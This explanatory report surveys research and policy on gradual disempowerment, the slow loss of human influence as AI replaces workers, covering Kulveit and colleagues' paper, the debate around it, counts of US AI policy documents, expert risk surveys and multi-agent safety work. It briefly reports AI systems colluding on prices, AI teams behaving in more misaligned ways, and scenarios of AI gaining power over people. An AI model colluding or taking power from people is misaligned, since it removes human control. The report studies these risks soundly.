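Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to speed this up, besides the competition between companies in Critch's story. A company can copy an AI system far faster than it can train an employee. Employers pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for software. Students and companies may also stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to acquire it, which makes replacement more likely. In a simple model they adapt from economists, wages rise during early automation and then collapse before machines can do everything.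 If that is right, rising wages would be poor evidence that workers are safe.

Their argument about states resembles Dafoe's: governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed taxpayers, skilled workers and motivated soldiers, and even dictators depend on police who will obey. AI could supply revenue, surveillance and eventually force. It could also draft and interpret laws until they became too complicated for anyone to follow without help.

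Their argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have spread from person to person, so those that ruined their communities tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and respond to cultural works, and a harmful idea might spread among them without needing healthy human followers. They give the example of Sydney, an erratic and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The example shows that such a loop can exist, but it is weak evidence for a culture that no longer needs people, because Sydney spread through people who found it interesting enough to share.

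Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less say in what the economy and the state do. In absolute disempowerment, they can't secure even basic needs, perhaps because automated companies outbid them for land and energy. Absolute disempowerment could end in extinction, but relative disempowerment is much easier to reach from present conditions, and believing in it doesn't require believing in the absolute kind.

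### A state that lives on AI companies

Tax revenue is the easiest case to follow with numbers. Suppose a country produces 100 a year, of which workers earn 60 and companies make 40 in profit. The government taxes both at 30%, so it collects 30, including 18 from wages. Over the next twenty years, AI doubles output to 200, but wages fall to 20 and profits rise to 180. At the same tax rate, the government now collects 60, with only 6 from wages.

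Workers need not be poorer. If the government keeps 30 for its own spending, as before, and pays the other 30 to working households, their income after tax is 44, compared with 42 at the start. But the government now loses less by neglecting them. Suppose it lets schools and clinics decay, and wages fall by a tenth as a result. Twenty years earlier, this would have cost it 1.8 out of 30, or 6% of its revenue. Now it costs 0.6 out of 60, or 1%. A single AI company that makes half of all profits pays 27 of the 60, so its threat to move abroad would get a minister's attention at once.

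Working households, which used to supply 60% of the government's revenue, now get about two-thirds of their income from the government. A more generous payment would make them richer but also more dependent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution in general replaces an economic problem with a political one, because people must then rely entirely on the state's goodwill when the state has less reason to show any.

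Their main evidence is the rentier state, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue and hardly needs to tax its citizens. Such governments tend to be less accountable to the public and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, though it was one already and most Norwegians still work and pay tax. The example above also leaves out votes. People who can still remove a government at an election have influence over it whatever they pay in tax, so the argument depends on how long elections remain effective once the other kinds of influence have gone. Studying oil states can't fully settle that, because even they have needed human soldiers and officials.

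### How losses spread, and what might prevent them

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the economy, the state and culture can spread harm, even though they might also let a healthy state restrain a harmful economy, or a healthy culture restrain the state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profit from replacing people would have similar reasons to lobby for it, and would have more money to do so as they succeeded.

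Protecting people from AI can also weaken the institution that protects them. A government that controls online content to protect people from manipulative AI gains power over what voters know. If citizens respond by demanding more direct democracy, the government becomes easier for whoever manipulates opinion to capture. All of this can happen without AI systems or people plotting to cause it.

Kulveit and colleagues sort possible remedies into four groups:

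- **Measurement:** recording AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much of what people read and watch comes from AI, and how hard new laws are to understand.
- **Limits on AI:** requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenues progressively.
- **Stronger human influence:** faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, and better forecasting tools.
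- **Alignment of whole systems:** basic research on how a society of people and AI systems could keep serving people.

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) treats limits on AI as stopgaps. Each limit gives up some economic gain, so companies have a reason to evade it, and countries that refuse it may grow faster than those that adopt it. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the loss of human influence. Its proposed measurements look like the most practical place to start, because a statistics office could begin collecting some of them before anyone agrees on how serious the danger is.

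### Who wrote it

Jan Kulveit worked at a research group on complex systems at Charles University in Prague, and Raymond Douglas worked at Telic Research. David Krueger was a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, and David Duvenaud was one at the University of Toronto. Deger Turan was at the AI Objectives Institute and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Nora Ammann belonged to the Prague group and to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder.

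The group did not fit neatly on either side of the old division of labour, but it was closer to technical safety research than to the governance institutes. It also drew mainly on earlier AI research by technical people, including Christiano, Critch and Krueger himself. It relied partly on Dafoe and on *Anarchy as Architect* for the history of states and competition. Governance researchers had therefore contributed some of the ideas, but other people combined them.

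### Would aligned AI systems warn people in time?

The main objection came in 2025 from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who doubted that the danger would remain if single-single alignment succeeded. He argued that if each person or organisation had a wise AI system that truly served it, people would ask these systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government, and would reject any that left them with no control. The argument does not require anyone to be public-spirited, because directors, shareholders and ministers like having power and would avoid arrangements that took it from them. Greenblatt made an exception for dangers that people can escape only by acting together. He also pointed out that Christiano had put a similar argument to Critch in 2021.

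Duvenaud called this an obvious objection that the paper had not directly addressed, and said he was unsure of the answer. He replied that even a perfectly loyal adviser might not be able to solve a problem that depends on what everyone else does. He asked readers to imagine several small states in an arms race, each with its own brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate a truce, but they might also compete to make binding threats first, or the weaker states might refuse a complicated deal for fear that it would eventually leave them powerless. Duvenaud thinks the main question is whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes more intelligent at once. If cooperation is easy, people might be fine, but if it is hard, they may walk into the trap "with eyes wide open".

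His other example is a population of monkeys whose forest lies beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have honest human representatives, who get rich more slowly than other people because they spend their time on the monkeys' interests, and so become a small, weak constituency. The city keeps bidding for the land or taxing it, and eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell, and go broke paying rent.

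A defender of the paper put the same idea more simply. Two teams of people and AI systems compete, and only the stronger survives. One tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but insists that its people stay in charge. The first team wins, and its people are no longer in charge. Greenblatt asked why both teams couldn't survive. He also thought it harmless to let AI systems make the decisions, provided that people still choose how to spend the proceeds. The model assumes much of its conclusion. Real companies and countries can often survive being somewhat less efficient than a rival, and the outcome depends on how large a handicap human control is.

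Others doubted that people would ask for advice or take it. One participant in the debate pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, and that nearly all of them would have warned him against price controls in Venezuela. This is a fair reply to the idea that warnings are enough, though a ruler who ignores advice about other people's welfare may still listen to advice about keeping his job.

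Greenblatt's argument is strongest when applied to people who already have power. He expected self-interest to leave *some* humans in control, and agreed that the existing distribution of power might be a problem and that a few people might use AI to seize much more. Like Christiano's reply to Critch, the argument is weaker for people who own very little, since an unemployed clerk who is warned of the danger still has no bargaining power. Another commenter on the paper reached a similar view by different reasoning, arguing that if AI systems don't seriously deceive their makers, own no property and don't fight a catastrophic war, their owners will stay in control, and the more likely danger is that a few people end up with the power. Most people lose their influence on either account, and the disagreement is over whether AI systems or a human elite would gain it.

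### Criticism of the premises

Another critique, *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, disputes the argument's starting premise that present societies are well enough aligned with human interests for the usual corrections to work. If they are not, measures that preserve people's current influence may not be enough. The essay also discusses a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, which describes a more psychological route to the same loss of influence, in which officials hand decisions to AI because people are slow, their own abilities decline from disuse, and they then find it harder to take the decisions back.

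*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing as stated. Its author is more interested in a version in which AI systems are somewhat misaligned but do not seek power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms proposed by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh, and notes that such accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption has held up well so far. It is less clear whether institutions will change as smoothly as the technology, and historians and political scientists are better placed to answer that question than AI researchers.

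### Growth in 2025 and 2026

The term spread quickly among people who worry about advanced AI. In April 2025 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by Fenwick (2025). 80,000 Hours said it was very uncertain how likely the danger was and what would help, and recommended more research as the best contribution most people could make. It named four organisations where someone might do that research, but not GovAI or CSET. The four were Kulveit's group in Prague, Forethought, Rethink Priorities and Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

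Its reading list included *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, another work from 2025. The title refers to the resource curse, the neglect of citizens seen in many rentier states. Drago and Laine argue that AI could have the same effect on governments and companies, because those that earn their income from machines have little reason to invest in people. Like Kulveit and colleagues, they treat income and power as one problem, but they put more weight on the incentives of the people at the top.

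Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very rapid AI progress, worked on coups. They worry that a head of state, a general or a company executive could use AI to seize power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Such a coup shares a cause with gradual disempowerment, because in both cases AI replaces people who could refuse to cooperate. But a coup has an identifiable culprit, so by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 test it is closer to misuse than to slow structural risk. Coups are also only part of Forethought's interests. In November 2026 its *ForeWord* newsletter carried an interview about whether the United States could use its lead in rocket launches to shut rivals out of space, and an essay on how AI models benefit from longer computation.

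80,000 Hours later commissioned a broader profile, on extreme power concentration. According to *New 80k problem profile*, a post by the profile's author, coups, extreme wealth and the public's declining ability to understand events could combine to put a few people in control. The author could not say how much each contributes, and found surprisingly little analysis of the public's declining understanding. In a footnote, the author calls the work on coups, gradual disempowerment and the intelligence curse the best so far, but adds that each covers only some of the possible scenarios. 80,000 Hours now lists power concentration among its core problems and gradual disempowerment one level down, among its "emerging priorities", so the danger that involves bad actors has moved up the agenda faster than the one that doesn't.

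Work on displacement has also grown, and most of it is still about income. Research by GovAI and the Brookings Institution found that many of the people whose jobs are most exposed to AI are also among the best placed to find new ones, according to a *Washington Post* story summarised by Ben's Bites, a technology news site. This finding is encouraging only if new jobs are available. In *The AI Labor Debate*, Tawil (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, set out three views of the future of work, in which AI hollows out jobs, reshapes them gradually or creates new ones. Tawil argued that governments can start preparing without knowing which view is right.

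Researchers who map AI risks have begun to include slow risks too, often in the same terms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from capable AI to its widespread use, then to people losing their jobs, and finally to people being unable to afford what they need to survive. It concludes that much of the prevention would have to happen late on the path, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. A government could follow that advice completely and still, like the one in the tax example, have no need to consult the citizens it provides for.

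AI companies seem to have given the political question little thought when *Gradual Disempowerment* came out. Duvenaud had spent two years asking people at the major developers, including founders, what a good future after AGI would look like in detail, and hardly anyone had an answer. The closest thing to a plan he found was a checklist by Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, which barely covered power, the state or what people would do. This evidence comes from one person's private conversations and does not cover later work, but Duvenaud had worked on safety research at Anthropic and was better placed than most critics to hear of any plan.

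Nobody has published a careful count of the people who study slow loss of influence. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that for many other risks the number is "in the tens". The second figure is not specific to gradual disempowerment, but if it applies there, alignment and control have at least ten times as many people. A staff member at Coefficient Giving, commenting on the power concentration profile, hoped to see ten times as many people usefully working on that risk by 2027. They offered to fund people who wanted to change careers, but warned that the first 50 would have a rough time because so much of the basic work of defining the problem remained.

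Research on gradual disempowerment may be limited more by a lack of established methods than by money. Duvenaud thought that research on AI systems that turn against their makers was still underfunded, and that gradual disempowerment was "much less shovel-ready as a discipline". A new alignment researcher can start with an existing model and an established experiment, while someone studying whether a government will keep listening to people it does not need must first decide what to measure.

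## How much do laws and policy documents say about slow structural risks?

Laws and policy documents specifically about AI contain very little about slow structural risks. The best evidence comes from a project that sorted about 1,000 such documents by the risks they cover, and from a closer study of 684 American federal documents. Rivalry between developers or states appears in 251 of the 684, and concentration of power in 21. These counts are relevant to the strictest of the four tests, whether anyone has proposed a measure against a risk and said who should carry it out. They cannot show what governance researchers studied, because policy documents are not research.

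### A map of about 1,000 documents

The documents come from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, which CSET maintains. It collects laws, regulations, standards and similar texts that directly address AI. For the American federal government, it has most laws and regulations enacted or proposed since 2020, most executive orders, and a selection of agency documents. The archive therefore includes bills that never passed as well as binding law.

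The MIT AI Risk Initiative worked with CSET researchers to classify these documents. They took their list of risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which gathers 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them into 24 categories. The 2024 version drew on 43 frameworks, most of which named some socioeconomic or environmental harm. That group of harms includes inequality and concentrated power, but also the energy that data centres use, regulators who fall behind, and races between developers, so a framework could be part of that majority without mentioning workers.

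Checking 1,000 documents for 24 risks takes 24,000 judgements, so the researchers used a language model. According to CSET, they compared five models with six human reviewers in a pilot on six documents, then chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. CSET's update, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), reported in April that the total had passed 1,000. The pilot was small, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative was still working on a systematic validation when it released these results.

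The model scored each document from 1 to 3 on every risk. A 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk. A 2 means it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures. A 3, which the researchers call good coverage, requires explicit measures with clear procedures, usually at least a paragraph long. For example, a bill that only says AI may eliminate jobs should get a 2. If it also told a labour ministry to collect quarterly figures on AI-related layoffs, and set out how employers must report them, it should get a 3.

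The documents most often covered security weaknesses in AI systems, failures of governance, unreliable systems, loss of privacy, and systems whose decisions nobody can explain. They least often covered the welfare of AI systems, risks from many AI agents interacting, the devaluation of human effort, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm. The pilot ranked the top risks slightly differently, but the same three risks came last. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the ranking mostly reflects American federal documents in English, many of them only proposals, and not the whole world.

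### American federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at the federal part of the archive. It includes only documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table shows the results for six of the 24 risks. The first count includes documents with good coverage.

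| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 16 |
| Inequality and job quality | 36 | 7 |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 1 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1 |

Competitive dynamics is close to what this report means by strategic structural risk. It covers races in which developers or states hurry AI into use and become more likely to release unsafe systems. The other five risks have 146 mentions between them, and some documents may mention more than one, so competitive dynamics appears in more federal documents than the other five combined. Governance researchers also gave competitive dynamics far more attention than the slow loss of human influence.

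However, only 16% of the documents that mention rivalry cover it well, compared with 25% for loss of human agency and 19% for inequality and job quality. Some of the 251 may not treat a race as a danger. American officials often cite competition with China as a reason to build AI faster, and a language model could misclassify such a passage as a warning. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that its classifier tends to produce false positives when a document contains a lot of language about governance. But even if the classifier were wrong about half of the 251, there would still be about six times as many documents on rivalry as on power centralisation.

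The same bias makes the small numbers more likely to be too high than too low, though the classifier could also have missed some documents. Only one document is in the good column for power centralisation, so the count would fall to zero if that document was misclassified.

None of the 24 categories is the same as gradual disempowerment. The nearest is probably the devaluation of human effort, which includes AI "destabilizing economic and social systems that rely on human effort". It appears in 16 documents, none of which sets out detailed measures against it. Much of the category for loss of human agency is about individuals, such as people who let AI make their decisions and then lose skills or control over their own lives, so it is a weaker match than its name suggests. A rule that a doctor must check an AI system's diagnosis could count under this category, but it would not protect an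 insurance clerk's bargaining power. A document about whether governments will still need their citizens might fall under several categories or none.

Seven documents have good coverage of inequality and job quality, and one has good coverage of power centralisation. Under the scoring rules, good coverage means that a document contains explicit measures, so these documents come close to passing the policy test and show that people in Washington have proposed something. But they make up at most about 1% of the 684. Toxic content, such as hate speech, has about as many mentions as inequality (38 against 36) but more than twice as many documents with good coverage (17 against 7).

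In every category, fewer than half of the documents that mention the risk cover it well, so thin treatment is not unique to slow risks. Slow risks stand out more because so few documents mention them at all. Hung and colleagues suggest this is partly because the harms are indirect, cumulative or not clearly anyone's responsibility.

### Laws that don't mention AI

The biggest weakness of these counts for judging slow risks is that AGORA usually leaves out general laws. A reform that moved taxation from wages to profits might do more to protect a government's revenue than any AI law, but it would not be in the archive unless it dealt with AI directly. The same is true of unemployment insurance, which pays eligible clerks whether or not software took their jobs. Competition authorities can act against a merger of two AI companies under competition laws written long before either company existed.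 Election law may matter most, since voting is the one form of influence that doesn't depend on a person's work or wealth.

This omission affects slow risks more than most others. A rule about securing AI models against theft will nearly always mention AI, so it should be in AGORA, but rules about wages, taxes and monopolies usually don't mention AI. The 21 documents on power centralisation therefore can't show that American law has no way to address it.

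The older laws may not be enough either. Employers pay for American unemployment insurance through payroll taxes, so its funding shrinks as they replace workers with AI. Competition law can stop a company from dominating a market, but ten competing companies with almost no staff could leave workers with as little leverage as a monopoly would. Somebody would have to check whether each general law still works when few people have jobs. Hung and colleagues recommend research on how general and AI-specific rules interact, which would be a start.

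Two other features of the data matter less. Hung and colleagues count a narrow bill and a major executive order equally, so the figures measure how widespread a topic is, not how much force the documents have. They also include proposals, some of which never became law. That is appropriate for the policy test, but it makes the counts too high for anyone who wants to know what companies must do.

State laws are also missing from the 684. States run much of the American system for unemployment and workplace protection, so they could be doing more about work than the federal figures indicate.

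### What experts fear

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* found that experts consider slow risks important, which makes it more concerning that few documents cover them. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. They estimated how likely each of the same 24 risks was to cause various levels of harm by late 2030.

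A risk counted as catastrophic if it led to more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as rights, privacy and democracy, for example a global democratic collapse. The experts judged two scenarios, one in which governments and organisations carry on as they are and one in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks from AI.

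The experts put the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation at 18% if nothing changes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 25%. Their estimate for competitive dynamics was 17%. Assuming practical mitigation efforts, the estimates fell to 11% for power centralisation and 7% for competitive dynamics. The estimate for inequality and unemployment with such efforts was also 11%. The experts therefore expected mitigation to do more to reduce the risk from competitive dynamics, which federal documents mention twelve times as often as power centralisation.

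Only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10% with practical efforts in place. Two of them, "dangerous capabilities" and "cyberattacks and weapons", each appear in more than 100 federal documents and have good coverage in at least 40. Of the other three, environmental harm has good coverage in two documents, inequality and unemployment in seven, and power centralisation in one.

When all 272 experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only cyberattacks and weapons ranked higher, at 26.8%. These picks have an advantage over the probability estimates, which experts gave only for risks in their own areas, because people who specialise in a risk may be especially worried about it. About 80 of the experts claimed expertise in power centralisation and 66 in inequality and job quality.

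The probabilities deserve less confidence than the ranking. The experts gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with practical efforts to reduce it, and earlier research has found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with strong records do. The $100 billion threshold is also low for a worldwide catastrophe, at about a thousandth of the world's annual output. A wave of job losses could easily exceed it and leave democracy intact. Readers can't tell from the figures whether the experts were imagining lost income, lost political influence or both.

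The five-year limit should instead have lowered the scores of slow risks, since a tax base that shrinks over twenty years would do most of its damage after 2030. The study also acknowledges that experts may find it easier to picture a catastrophic security failure than a catastrophic social change. Slow risks scored highly despite both problems, which suggests either that experts think these risks are moving quickly or that many had faster kinds of harm in mind, such as a few companies gaining control of an industry within years.

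The description of practical efforts was deliberately short, so each expert may have pictured different policies. An expert who thought mainly of safety tests for models would expect them to do little about unemployment. In their comments, experts mostly attributed the persistence of these risks to economics, such as the cost advantages of owning a lot of computing power and the way commercial and political power reinforce each other. The study connects these comments to Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment.

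*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a plain-language summary from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, concludes that such problems may call for competition policy and labour protections as well as technical fixes. These are the kinds of law that AGORA is most likely to leave out. The gap between expert concern and federal documents is therefore partly due to AGORA's omissions, though nobody has measured how much of the gap they explain.

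The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were. Finance and insurance got the highest possible median rating, "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks. But Hung and colleagues found the sector in only 93 federal documents, compared with 415 for national security. Office administration and other support services appear in 36, none of which covers the sector well. Slow risks would grow in workplaces like these. The comparison is only suggestive, because many of the experts' worries about finance concerned fraud and security, and general financial regulation already covers much of what banks do.

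Nearly all the experts agreed that ordinary users were extremely vulnerable to power centralisation. For most risks, they assigned the main responsibility for prevention to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Companies that gain power from AI have little reason to limit that power, so governments would have to do more to prevent its centralisation.

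### Three proposals before Congress

The federal documents in the study end in January 2026, and Congress has since become much more active. By early December there were three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*, for the newsletter Transformer. All three proposals, none of which is law, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

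- **The FRONTIER Act:** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill also uses independent organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act:** this discussion draft, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

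Hashim and colleagues mention no provision in any of them on jobs, taxes or the concentration of power. Their short comparison could have left out a minor clause, but probably not a major programme. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, had a similar focus. It covered transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, and applied to a few large developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

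The main provisions would do little about slow risks. Like companies' safety frameworks, the evaluations are limited because they examine one model at a time. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act covers actions that nobody intended, so it wouldn't apply to an insurer that deliberately automates its claims department. The insurer is also not a frontier developer, so it could buy an approved model and automate the department without breaking any of the rules that Hashim and colleagues describe.

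The SAFE AI Act addresses strategic structural risk. It would let a federal body require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. If a limit binds every American developer at once, no company loses ground to a domestic rival by obeying it, but foreign developers could still race ahead. Most of the act's measures would also take 18 months to start, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

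Slower progress would also help somewhat with slow risks, as Barnett and Scher expected a halt to do, but companies would still have the same reasons to replace people. The oversight requirement, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would keep people involved in developing frontier AI, but very few people work in that field.

The executive branch has also focused on model safety. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration set up voluntary early government access to advanced models after reports that one of Anthropic's models could find and exploit software flaws unusually fast. The trade publication TechTarget contrasts that quick response with policymakers' much lower urgency about work and concentrated power.

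None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so they would at least leave states free to go further. Congress could also add a provision on slow risks without designing a new welfare system. Kulveit and colleagues suggested recording AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital. All three proposals would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which already contains the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates employees' share of national income.

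## Did technical researchers or economists cover what governance research left?

Technical researchers and economists covered parts of what governance research left. Technical researchers produced a small body of work on how groups of AI systems behave, and economists produced a much larger one on wages and inequality. Few people in either field asked how people who lose their wages might then lose political influence. The economist Daron Acemoglu is the clearest exception. Critics of the technology industry wrote about political power, but mostly about the companies gaining it.

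### Many people, many systems

The year before Critch published his story about automated companies, he and David Krueger suggested what technical researchers could do about dangers of that kind. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sets out 29 research directions that might help humanity survive advanced AI.

Critch and Krueger describe the use of AI as delegation and sort it by the number of people and AI systems involved. An accountant who asks a chatbot to check a spreadsheet is one person delegating to one system, while banks whose trading programs deal with one another are many parties delegating to many systems. Critch and Krueger thought safety researchers had concentrated on the case of one person and one system. They expected that case to be short-lived because, once a powerful system exists, its developers will want to sell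 copies and rival groups will want to reproduce it. They also expected outsiders to demand a say in how the owners use the system, and thought the owners might disagree among themselves.

It is less obvious that this calls for technical work in advance. The Montreal Protocol gives some reason for optimism, since governments agreed to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. The "flash crash" of May 2010 is less encouraging. The trading algorithms of competing firms interacted, and the American stock market suddenly plunged. Critch and Krueger argued that it was wise to prepare, though they didn't predict which example would prove the better guide.

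One of their scenarios, an early version of Critch's story, anticipated much of the economic argument for gradual disempowerment by more than four years. In it, once automated companies can supply one another and keep growing without humans, people have nothing left to trade and so no leverage over what the companies do. They wrote that avoiding this would require ways of coordinating that keep people economically relevant.

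The research direction closest to this problem is a search for "human-compatible equilibria", meaning economic and social roles in which nobody gains much by replacing a person with a machine. In the example given of a role that fails this test, Alice writes a blog to attract clients to her small business. Her competitors hire firms to tune their blogs for search engines. To keep up, she pays such a firm to design her layout, then to choose her headlines, and finally to write every post.

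They make the idea precise using game theory. Two players each submit a computer program, and the programs play a game against each other. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player, having seen the other's program, wants to replace her own. Suppose one program, P, is a model of how a human, H, makes decisions, and the other, Q, is an AI system. If P and Q are in equilibrium, and P accurately predicts how H would behave towards Q, nobody has a reason to replace H with a machine. A person may fail this test by being slower than software, deciding worse, or being unable to show others exactly how she reached a decision.

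Critch and Krueger ask whether such an equilibrium exists beyond the trivial case of a game that rewards only players who can prove they are human. The answer matters for policy because a law that only a person may approve an insurance claim would work much like the trivial game. It would keep a clerk employed, but her employer would need her only because of the law, so her bargaining power would last only as long as the government kept the law in place.

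Twelve of the 29 directions are about one person and one AI system, and four are about many people and many AI systems. Critch and Krueger also deliberately limited the agenda to human extinction, leaving out futures in which humanity survives in a poor condition, so it does not cover a country whose citizens live comfortably but have no influence over their government.

### What counts of safety papers show

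AI companies published little on interactions between AI systems in the years that followed. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training, 19 about interpreting what happens inside a model, 10 about making systems robust to unusual inputs, and 9 about testing for dangerous abilities. None was mainly about multi-agent safety, the study of risks from interactions between AI systems.

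The count of zero understates the companies' work. Google DeepMind staff had helped build Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI systems cooperate, but the search missed this work, for instance because a paper's first author worked elsewhere or its title lacked the right keywords. Dafoe, by then at Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that supports such research. Still, Delaney and colleagues expected progress to be slow without outside funding. When several companies' systems cause harm together, blame is hard to assign, so each company has less reason to prevent the harm.

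For slow structural risk, the study's definition of its subject matters more than its count of zero. The study counted only research on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents, so a paper on how automation affects workers' bargaining power would not have qualified, whoever wrote it.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, cast a wider net. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI by authors at five large companies and six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. With keywords and then a language model, they identified 1,178 of these, about 12%, as research on safety and reliability. The model put each paper in one of eight categories:

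- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- interpretability and transparency
- ethics and bias
- privacy and security
- multi-agent and agentic safety
- risks after a product's release
- policy and governance

Some of these categories are broad. The one for risks after release includes effects on society, but its definition is about matters such as addictive products, persuasion and misinformation. No category is specifically about job loss or political influence. Research on the safety of AI agents was "notably absent" among the companies.

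Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for areas where deployed AI could do serious harm, such as medicine, finance and misinformation. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers covered any of these areas. The search terms for commercial uses included "hiring" and "recruiting", which would find studies of software that selects job applicants but probably miss studies of employers who stop hiring.

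These counts could miss research on labor at these institutions. An economist writing about wages has little reason to use words like "safety" or "robustness", and Anthropic publishes an economic index of how people use its models. The counts are better evidence of which topics people look for. Both teams set out to find gaps in research on AI risk, and neither listed the loss of human influence as a separate topic.

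### Researchers who studied the whole system

Some technical researchers looked beyond the single AI system. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, founded in Prague in 2022 by Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak, began with the boundaries between systems with different goals, such as an AI system and its developer, or a developer and a government. Most alignment research concentrates on one boundary and assumes problems at the others are separate, or that a well-aligned AI will solve them later. The group expected the problems to affect one another. For example, an AI system that is good at understanding and persuading people could change the politics that determine how governments regulate its developer.

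One of the group's projects bears directly on whether states will keep serving people. Game theory has good mathematics for relations between equals, such as two competing companies, but much less for relations between a whole and its parts, such as a company and its staff or a country and its politicians. The group wanted a "vertical game theory" to describe how the whole and its parts shape each other. A successful theory might help explain when an institution serves its members and when it exploits them, though it would still need evidence about real institutions.

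The group named Critch and Krueger's work on many people and many AI systems as some of the closest to its own. A commenter on the group's announcement objected that the boundary between developers and a single AI was far more difficult and lethal than all the others. Kulveit later led *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the fullest account of the slow loss of human influence came partly from this small technical tradition.

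*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), published a month after that paper, is the broadest survey of how AI systems could fail together. Its 44 authors include Kulveit and Atoosa Kasirzadeh. They distinguish miscoordination, in which systems with the same goal get in each other's way, from conflict between systems with different goals, and from collusion, in which systems cooperate when they should compete. For instance, sellers' pricing software might collude to keep petrol expensive.

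Researchers tested miscoordination with language models that chose how a car should respond to an emergency vehicle. They trained one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Each model had learned a sensible rule, but combining them led to a failure to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

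Hammond and colleagues also state that aligning each AI system with its owner isn't enough to prevent conflict if the owners' interests differ. This supports Critch's side of his argument with Christiano, as does an experiment by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026). In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, they gave 12 tasks to teams of aligned models in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. The teams found more useful solutions than single models but behaved in more misaligned ways. If the same happens in real companies, competition will favour the less aligned arrangement, much as it pushed the boards in Critch's example to stop supervising their automated executives.

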